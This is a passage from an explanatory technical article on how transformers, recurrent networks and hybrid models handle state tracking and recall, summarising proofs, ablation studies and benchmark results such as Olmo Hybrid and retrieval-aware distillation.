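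These rotations all commute, since turning a plane by 30 degrees and then by 50 is the same as turning it by 50 and then by 30. Shuffles don't commute, so the rotations can't represent them directly. Lahoti and colleagues therefore say that the limit they remove mainly concerns solvable groups.

### Nested brackets

Bhattamishra and colleagues, who proved that index lookup favours transformers, also proved that another task favours recurrent networks. The task is to check whether a string of round and square brackets, such as "([])()", is well formed and never has more than two brackets open at once. A recurrent network needs to remember only which brackets are open and in what order. There are seven possibilities, plus an eighth state for strings that already contain an error, so three bits of memory are enough for a string of any length.

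The lower bound for one-layer transformers uses Alice and Bob again, but now Alice has the odd positions of the string and Bob has the even ones. The output of softmax attention is one sum divided by another, so each of them can add up the terms for their own positions and send the totals. For a transformer of width $m$ with $H$ heads and $p$-bit numbers, they exchange about $3m(p+\log N)H$ bits. In a string such as `[]()`, Alice has all the opening brackets and Bob has all the closing ones, so they have to compare the type of every pair. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that the task in general takes at least $N-1$ bits, so $mH$ must grow almost in proportion to the length.

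In the experiments, a one-layer transformer of width 256 was nearly perfect up to 100 tokens but struggled with longer strings, while an LSTM with 64 units remained nearly perfect at 400. The transformer probably failed to learn a solution that it had room for, since the bound requires a width of only about six for 400 tokens and 16-bit numbers. The separation applies only to one-layer transformers, as two-layer transformers can recognise these strings and did so in the experiments. It also doesn't cover linear recurrent networks, which include state-space models and linear attention, but only nonlinear ones such as LSTMs.

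### How transformers track state

A transformer has no state to update, but it can reread all the updates and combine them in a different order. For parity, the first layer can compute the parity of each pair of bits, the second can combine pairs into fours, and so on, which takes about $\log_2 n$ layers for $n$ bits. Researchers call such methods shortcuts because they take far fewer steps than there are updates.

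Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained and fine-tuned transformers to follow shuffles, then looked for the procedure the models used. They trained simple classifiers to read the current arrangement from the vectors at each layer. They also ran an interchange intervention, in which they changed the first shuffle and then restored the original vectors from the start of the sequence up to some position, in one layer at a time.

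Different procedures should produce different patterns across the layers. If the model simulated the shuffles one by one, each layer would complete one more step. If it combined them in pairs, then fours, then eights, the stretch of input combined at each position would double at every layer, as would the stretch that had to be restored to recover the right answer.

The models consistently learned one of two procedures. One was this repeated doubling, called an associative scan. The other worked out whether the overall shuffle amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then used a scan to find the right one among the rest. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. Models that used the odd-or-even check were sometimes much less accurate on long sequences. Which procedure a model learned depended largely on chance,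 although training on a suitable intermediate task could steer it towards either one.

A scan has to store more than a recurrent model does. The starting state of each stretch it combines isn't available until the final round, so the scan must record where every possible starting state would lead. In a system with 100 states, the current state takes about 7 bits, while a table of outcomes for all 100 takes about 660. Shuffles are an unusually easy case because the table is just another shuffle.

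Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that the transformer architecture is poorly suited to state tracking. If a model computes each state from the previous one, the new state must appear in a higher layer than the old one, so the model runs out of layers after enough updates. Lower layers at later tokens also cannot use a conclusion formed in a higher layer. In one of their examples, a man with a fishing pole drives to the bank. A model interprets this as a river bank when answering one question, then tells the user that the bank is likely to have an ATM. They also asked a version of Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100. It answered "lower" to guesses of 60 and 41, then "higher" to a guess of 70.

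Limited depth alone can't explain errors like these, because a 32-layer model that combined updates in pairs could in principle handle billions of updates. Mozer and colleagues accept that a logarithmic number of layers is enough for many tracking problems, but point out that a model may not learn the solution. They say that writing out intermediate steps helps, because it gives the low layers a result from the high layers as input, but they consider this wasteful for inferences that people make automatically.

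### Why recall and tracking pull apart

Recall requires a model to keep every past item separate, because any of them might be the answer, while state tracking requires it to merge each item into a summary. After 1,000 shuffles of five objects, storing the current arrangement takes about 7 bits. Storing every shuffle so that the model can recall any one of them takes about 6,900 bits.

With a forget gate, the weight that output $t$ gives token $i$ in the unrolled recurrence includes the product of all the gate values after token $i$. For recall, this product weakens old pairs, so the best value for every gate is 1. For parity, the sign of the product is the answer, since it shows whether the number of 1s after token $i$ is odd. Softmax attention has no such product. The tokens between $i$ and $t$ can reduce token $i$'s weight but can't reverse its sign, and a single head without position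 information would give the same result if those tokens were reordered.

A recurrent head that both tracks state and stores key-value pairs can corrupt the stored values. If it tracks parity by flipping the sign of its whole state at every 1, it also flips every stored value, so a value is recalled with the wrong sign whenever an odd number of 1s has followed it. The delta rule is less disruptive because a reflection along one key leaves pairs stored under perpendicular keys unchanged. A layer can also assign tracking and storage to different heads.

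Experiments suggest that models can gain state tracking without much effect on recall. In Grazzi and colleagues' tests of language models with about 340 million parameters, negative eigenvalues changed DeltaNet's scores on three extraction and question-answering tasks from 35.2 to 37.2, from 28.7 to 33.1 and from 11.8 to 6.6, with no clear trend. Mamba's scores on the same tasks fell by 0.3 to 2.9 points. Mamba-3 tracks parity perfectly and Mamba-2 fails at it, but at 1.5 billion parameters Mamba-3 scored 28.5 on extracting facts from web pages and Mamba-2 scored 30.7. A transformer of the same size scored 48.9. Lahoti and colleagues attribute this weakness to the fixed-size state and expect designers to use such layers mainly alongside attention.

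### Whether recurrent models track better as a class

Recurrent models can have the advantage in state tracking when their transitions can flip, rotate or rearrange the state. These models include classical recurrent networks, DeltaProduct, RWKV-7 and, for some problems, Mamba-3 and DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues. Carrying a state from token to token isn't enough on its own. Unmodified Mamba and DeltaNet did no better than a transformer on parity, and Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba have the same limit as transformers on shuffles. S4 and Mamba did show a small practical advantage in their experiments, needing no more layers than transformers, and often fewer, on shuffles that don't commute.

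Researchers disagree about whether full state tracking rules out parallel training. Mozer and colleagues write that tracking an arbitrary state indefinitely requires training that processes tokens in order, which would give up the parallel computation that makes large models practical to train. But DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues, which they recommend, trains in parallel. The two positions are compatible because matrix products can be grouped in any way, so hardware can combine the transitions of a linear recurrence in pairs, as a transformer's scan does. Nonlinear updates have no general shortcut of this kind. Any system with finitely many states can be written as a linear recurrence with one matrix for each type of update, but the matrices may need as many rows as the system has states. That is feasible for five objects but not for everything a long story might describe.

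Tracking state seems to help only slightly with predicting ordinary text. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with negative eigenvalues and found that they predicted general web text slightly worse, but code and mathematics better. DeltaProduct with three reflections predicted text somewhat better than DeltaNet and did better on inputs longer than those it was trained on, but it also had more parameters and took more computation. Siems and colleagues suggest that it improved on long inputs because several reflections per token let it forget in fewer steps. If so, the improvement isn't evidence that the model uses its ability to track state.

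## How hybrid models divide recall between attention and recurrence

Hybrid models combine softmax-attention layers, which recall exactly but need a growing cache, with recurrent layers, which recall less but have a fixed memory. If a text needs only a few exact lookups at each step, a few attention layers could handle those and recurrent layers could handle everything else. Wen and colleagues proved that, in theory, one attention layer is enough.

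Replacing attention layers with recurrent ones saves a lot of memory. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that, for an input of about 32,000 tokens to a 7-billion-parameter model, an ordinary attention layer stores 512 MiB, one whose heads share keys and values stores 128 MiB, and their recurrent layer stores 1.05 MiB. By 2026 hybrids had become the leading design among the best open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and the Qwen, Nemotron and MiniMax families, according to Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*.

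### Computing an address and fetching the item

*Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* proves that a small hybrid can solve some tasks that neither a purely attention-based model nor a purely recurrent one can solve efficiently. In these tasks, the answer depends on a stretch of text $u$ and a small control value $v$, which determines what to return from $u$ and may come from far back in the input.

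The simpler of its two main tasks is selective copying, which differs from Gu and Dao's task of the same name. The vocabulary contains number tokens from #1 to #$N$ and $M$ ordinary tokens. The model has to find the most recent number, say #$k$, and output the $k$-th token from the end. Given

Q #4 R #3 B C D E

the most recent number is #3, so the answer is C.

As in index lookup, a purely recurrent model must store every token that the last number could point to, which takes on the order of $N \log_2 M$ bits. Stacking recurrent layers doesn't avoid this, because the stack is equivalent to one layer with the layers' combined state.

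A transformer is limited by its attention window, the number of recent tokens each layer can read. Its output can depend only on as many recent tokens as the windows of all its layers add up to. For example, two inputs of length $L$ might have identical second halves and contain numbers only in their first halves. If the last number differs, the correct answers may differ too, but a transformer whose windows add up to less than $L/2$ gives the same output for both. A transformer with unlimited attention avoids this limit by keeping the whole input in its cache.

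The hybrid has two layers. The first is a simplified Mamba layer whose state holds the most recent number:

$$H_t = (1-\Delta_t)\,H_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, c(x_t)$$

Here $c(x_t)$ is a binary code for the token, with entries of 1 and −1. The step size $\Delta_t$ is 1 for a number token and 0 for any other, so each number overwrites the state and other tokens don't change it. At the end of the input, the state contains the code for $k$, which the layer adds to the last token's vector.

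The second layer is an attention head. Each position's key is the code for its distance from the end, and the last token's query is the code for $k$, multiplied by a factor $\eta$. Two codes with $d$ entries have a dot product of $d$ if they are the same and at most $d-2$ if they aren't. In a window of $N$ tokens, the right position therefore gets a weight of at least

$$\frac{1}{1+(N-1)e^{-2\eta}}$$

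With $N = 1{,}000$ and $\eta = 6$, that is 99.4%. The head then copies the token at that position.

Suppose the input has a million tokens, $N$ is 1,000 and the vocabulary has 4,096 ordinary tokens. A recurrent model needs a state on the order of 12,000 bits, and a transformer's windows must add up to at least 500,000 tokens. The hybrid needs about ten bits of recurrent state and a window of 1,000 tokens, and its vectors grow only with the logarithms of the vocabulary size and the input length.

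The hybrid still satisfies the storage bound, since the 1,000 tokens in its window also carry about 12,000 bits. Its advantage over the recurrent model is that it needs fewer parameters. An attention cache can grow without new weights, while a Mamba layer needs more weights to get a larger state. The proof limits only the size of the state, so this advantage depends on a Mamba layer's state size being tied to its parameter count.

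The second task is the variant of associative recall whose lower bounds came up earlier. Bits scattered through the text spell out the key in binary, and the answer is the token after that key's last occurrence. If A, B, C and D have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, then

C B 1 A D 0

asks for C, and the answer is B. The recurrent layer works as a shift register, moving the stored bits along by one place whenever a new bit arrives. Two attention layers then run the usual induction circuit, except that the query comes from the recurrent state and not from the current token. On random text the attention window can be short. With 1,000 possible words, there is a 99% chance that all of them have appeared in the last 11,500 tokens or so. A rare key that occurred once, long ago, would fall outside the window.

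In the paper's experiments, trained two-layer hybrids with a recurrent layer followed by attention solved selective copying perfectly with about 2,000 parameters, while pure models with six times as many reached about 90%. Hybrids with the attention layer first did no better than the pure models, as expected if the model must compute the address before the lookup. On recall with decoding, a three-layer hybrid passed 50% accuracy, while no pure model exceeded 40%. Most of these transformers had restricted attention windows, as the theory assumes, so these results are weak evidence about transformers with full attention.

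Merrill and Li's group proved a related result: hybrids can solve some problems resembling code execution that neither transformers nor Gated DeltaNet can solve alone. The proof that transformers can't solve them assumes an unproven conjecture in complexity theory. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) gives lower bounds that don't rely on such a conjecture.

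### Hybrids trained on ordinary text

Olmo Hybrid is a 7-billion-parameter model with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. Its recurrent layers use the negative eigenvalues that Grazzi and colleagues introduced for state tracking. Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens, with nearly the same recipe as an existing model, Olmo 3. It reached Olmo 3's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and matched Olmo 3's MMLU score with 49% fewer.

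On RULER, the set of synthetic long-context tests, Olmo 3 was ahead at 4,000 tokens and the hybrid was ahead from 8,000:

| Model and method of extending the context | 4k | 16k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, rescaled position encodings | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, rescaled position encodings | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, position encodings removed | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens compares the last row with the first, so part of it comes from a change that was not made to Olmo 3. When both models use the same method, the gain is 6 points. Only a quarter of Olmo 3's layers have full attention. The rest can read only the last 4,096 tokens, and the hybrid replaces these with recurrent layers. The experiment shows that recurrent layers work better alongside full attention than short-window layers do, and use about a fifteenth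 of the memory. It does not compare the hybrid with a transformer that has full attention in every layer.

IBM trained two Granite 4.0 models on the same data, one with attention throughout and a hybrid with attention in only 4 of its 40 layers. How closely the rest of their training matched is unknown. Bandarkar and colleagues tested both on finding hidden facts. In English, the hybrid scored 75.2% at 8,000 tokens, against 80.4% for the attention-only model, but at 64,000 tokens it scored 61.6% against 47.2%. Across ten other languages, the hybrid scored lower at both lengths, with 52.1% against 71.2% at 8,000 tokens and 34.9% against 38.1% at 64,000.

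Recall also depends on how the layers are arranged. In *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained 17 models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, mostly at about 430 million parameters. The hybrids had equal numbers of Mamba and attention layers, and the attention layers had a window of 2,000 tokens. When the layers alternated, putting Mamba first gave better results overall, but putting attention first gave better recall on short inputs. Designs that ran the two in parallel did better on long inputs if a trained layer combined their outputs. Averaging the outputs instead hurt recall.

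Recall correlated only moderately with the models' language-modelling performance (0.54), while commonsense reasoning correlated strongly with it (0.81). A designer who picks a layout by its language-modelling performance may therefore pick one that has poor recall.

Hybrids sometimes do better with an attention layer first. When Bandarkar's group converted transformers into hybrids using multilingual text, all four layouts that began with an attention layer learned faster than the standard layout, which begins with recurrent layers. The training runs were short, the models were small, and the group measured text prediction rather than recall, so these findings don't directly contradict the recall results.

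### Silencing the attention layers

Bick and colleagues blocked only nine attention heads in Zamba-2. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) turned off all attention in three other hybrids. Two were versions of RecurrentGemma, with 2 and 9 billion parameters and about one attention layer for every two recurrent ones. The third was Jamba-Mini-1.6, with one attention layer for every seven recurrent ones.

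In the test, the models had to retrieve one sentence, about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park, hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of essays. With no attention heads active, all three models scored 0%, even though the scoring gave partial credit for fragments of the sentence. Repeating the context and question in the prompt, which helps pure recurrent models, didn't restore retrieval.

Michalak and Abreu then kept only the heads with the most sharply focused weights. They report that keeping about 15% of the heads, or 5 of Jamba's 32 per layer, left retrieval nearly perfect. However, they also describe Jamba's accuracy in the same experiment as starting to decline below 27 heads and dropping sharply at 6. With 5 heads, Jamba's MMLU score was 6 points below normal, and with none it was about 42 points below. On GLUE, a set of simpler language-understanding tests, it lost less than 10 points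 in both cases.

The smaller RecurrentGemma normally scored 50.3%. When its attention layers could not attend to the hidden sentence while the model generated its answer, the score fell to 3.7%. When they could attend only to that sentence during generation, the score rose to 85.7%. So this model's answer depends on attention to the original tokens during generation.

Michalak and Abreu conclude that recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval, but they never disabled those layers, and they used a single hidden sentence in 100 prompts. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) removed each kind of layer in turn from Qwen3.5. Removing attention harmed the model's answers to questions about a document more than removing recurrence did, while the reverse was true for predicting ordinary text.

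In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) looked for function vectors and found a similar split on tasks other than retrieval. A function vector is a head's average output on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding it to a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. In two hybrids with 1.2 and 1.5 billion parameters, the heads with the strongest function vectors were mainly in the attention layers. In the smaller one, a version of Zamba2, only 192 of the 2,560 heads are attention heads.

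The other hybrid, Hymba, runs attention and Mamba side by side in each layer. Adding function vectors to its attention heads alone helped less than adding them to both the attention and Mamba parts, so the recurrent part also contributed. The method worked well when the answers came from the model's stored knowledge and poorly when the model had to understand a paragraph. It therefore shows where hybrids represent the task, but gives only indirect evidence about where they look up information. A pure Mamba-2 model hardly responded to function vectors, and the researchers suspect that it learns from examples in some other way.

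### Keeping ten attention heads

If a few attention heads do the retrieval, a designer could keep those heads and make everything else recurrent. Bick, Xing and Gu tried this in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*. They had previously restored a single attention head to a recurrent copy of Llama.

The new method first silences each head of a trained transformer in turn and measures how much accuracy falls on a synthetic dictionary task. It keeps the heads that lower accuracy most when silenced and replaces each of the rest with a Mamba-2 head. It then trains the new heads to reproduce the output of each original layer, and finally trains the whole model to reproduce the transformer's predictions.

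Llama-3.2-1B has 512 heads, so ten heads are 2% of them. The table gives its accuracy in percent on the dictionary task and on extracting facts from web pages. The last two columns give its average over groups of tests as a share of the original model's average. The retrieval-heavy group contains five tests, including the two shown.

| Attention heads kept | Dictionary | Web extraction | Retrieval-heavy tests | Knowledge tests |
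|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 49.2 | 101.4 |
| 5 | 90.0 | 66.0 | 88.3 | 100.1 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 101.3 |
| 20 | 99.3 | 72.5 | 95.8 | 101.9 |
| Original transformer | 99.3 | 78.6 | 100 | 100 |

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, ten heads recovered 96.4% of the original model's performance on the retrieval-heavy tests. This average includes the dictionary task, which was also used to choose the heads. Without that task, ten heads recovered about 93% for Llama and 95% for Qwen, while students with no attention reached about two thirds. The gain from the heads is still large, but smaller than the 96.4% average suggests.

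Which heads the student keeps matters more than how many. A student that kept all 96 heads in three evenly spaced layers scored either 82% or 95.5% on the retrieval-heavy tests, depending on the layers. The better set included two layers that contain some of the most important retrieval heads.

Bick, Xing and Gu also report that the recurrent state can shrink to an eighth of its size once attention handles retrieval. With 20 heads kept, this lowered performance on the retrieval-heavy tests from 95.8% to 90.0%, and accuracy on the dictionary task from 99.3% to 90.0%. Halving the state again lowered dictionary accuracy to 72.6%. Their memory figures, 11 MB for 4,096 tokens against 134 MB for the original transformer, are based on the smaller state, so the model with the 95% result doesn't get the full memory saving.

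The loss from a smaller state also shows that the recurrent layers still help with retrieval. When the researchers silenced heads of the finished hybrid one by one, 11 of the 20 attention heads tested were crucial, as were 5 of the 492 recurrent heads. All the models had fewer than 3 billion parameters, and larger models may spread retrieval over more heads.

### What the recurrent layers could do

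These ablations show which layers a model relies on for recall after training with both kinds. They don't show that recurrent layers are incapable of recall, because removing attention could stop recall even if the recurrent layers could have learned to do it.

The recurrent layers in a hybrid model could probably learn recall but don't, because attention already handles it. Hybrids score 0% on recall when their attention is ablated, far below what pure recurrent models achieve. Ordinary text contains few recall tokens, and once attention predicts those well, learning recall in the recurrent layers would reduce the loss very little.

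A second weakness of ablation is that silencing a component gives later layers inputs that never occurred in training. The model may fail because of those inputs, even if the missing component did not hold the answer. Two studies from September 2026 avoid this by substituting activations from another prompt.

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B by letting each model read a context, then erasing either the attention cache or the recurrent state before asking a question. With only the attention cache, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up dictionary entries and list items. With only the recurrent state, they scored zero, even on very short lists. For an instruction such as "answer only in French", the recurrent state alone preserved 70% to 80% of the normal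 accuracy, and the attention cache alone about 1%.

They then gave the model the attention cache from one context and the recurrent state from another. Each context had its own dictionary and required language. In at least 99% of cases, the answer gave the value from the first context in the language required by the second. Both memories came from normal reading, so damage is an unlikely explanation. A full state can't explain the zero on short lists either, since a few entries take up almost no room. More likely, these models never learned to use the recurrent state for exact lookup.

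In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) used questions that take two lookups. For example, a ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the office, and the model has to output where the ball is. They copied the vector at the last token of this prompt into a second story in which Alice is in the garden. If the vector already contains the answer, the model should output "office". If it contains only the key, Alice, the model should look up her location in the second story and output "garden".

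They repeated this at every layer of twelve models. In hybrids that alternate the two kinds of layer, the key became steadily more usable up to the input of an attention layer. After that layer, the key had less influence and the answer took its place. In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of this conversion, although only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens are attention layers. Replacing the outputs of certain recurrent layers with outputs computed with a different name moved part of the lookup to that name. The recurrent layers carry the key and attention retrieves the item, much as in the construction for selective copying.

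The division wasn't complete. The researchers also wrote a different fact into the memory of the recurrent layers that come after the last attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds that the model would answer with that fact by between 1.3 and 2.7. A factor of 2.7 would raise a probability of 10% to about 23%. The effect depended on the key and not on the fact's position in the prompt, so these layers were doing associative recall. Neither the architecture nor the training explained which hybrids did this.

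Bandarkar's group found that attention layers in hybrid models put more of their weight on the most recent tokens than those in ordinary transformers do, so the hybrid layers don't specialise entirely in distant lookup.

Hybrids separate two parts of recall that a pure model has to do with one kind of layer. Working out what to look for takes little memory, and recurrent layers do it well. Hybrids learn to use attention to pick one item out of many by its key, and a small number of heads can do most of this lookup. If the two kinds of layer were interchangeable in practice, the lookup should be spread over both, with most of it in the recurrent layers, which are usually the majority. But both explanations of the recall gap predict a strong preference for attention, whether recurrent layers lack the memory for exact lookup or merely learn it more slowly. Telling them apart would require removing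 the attention layers from a trained hybrid and then training the recurrent layers on recall, which none of these studies did.
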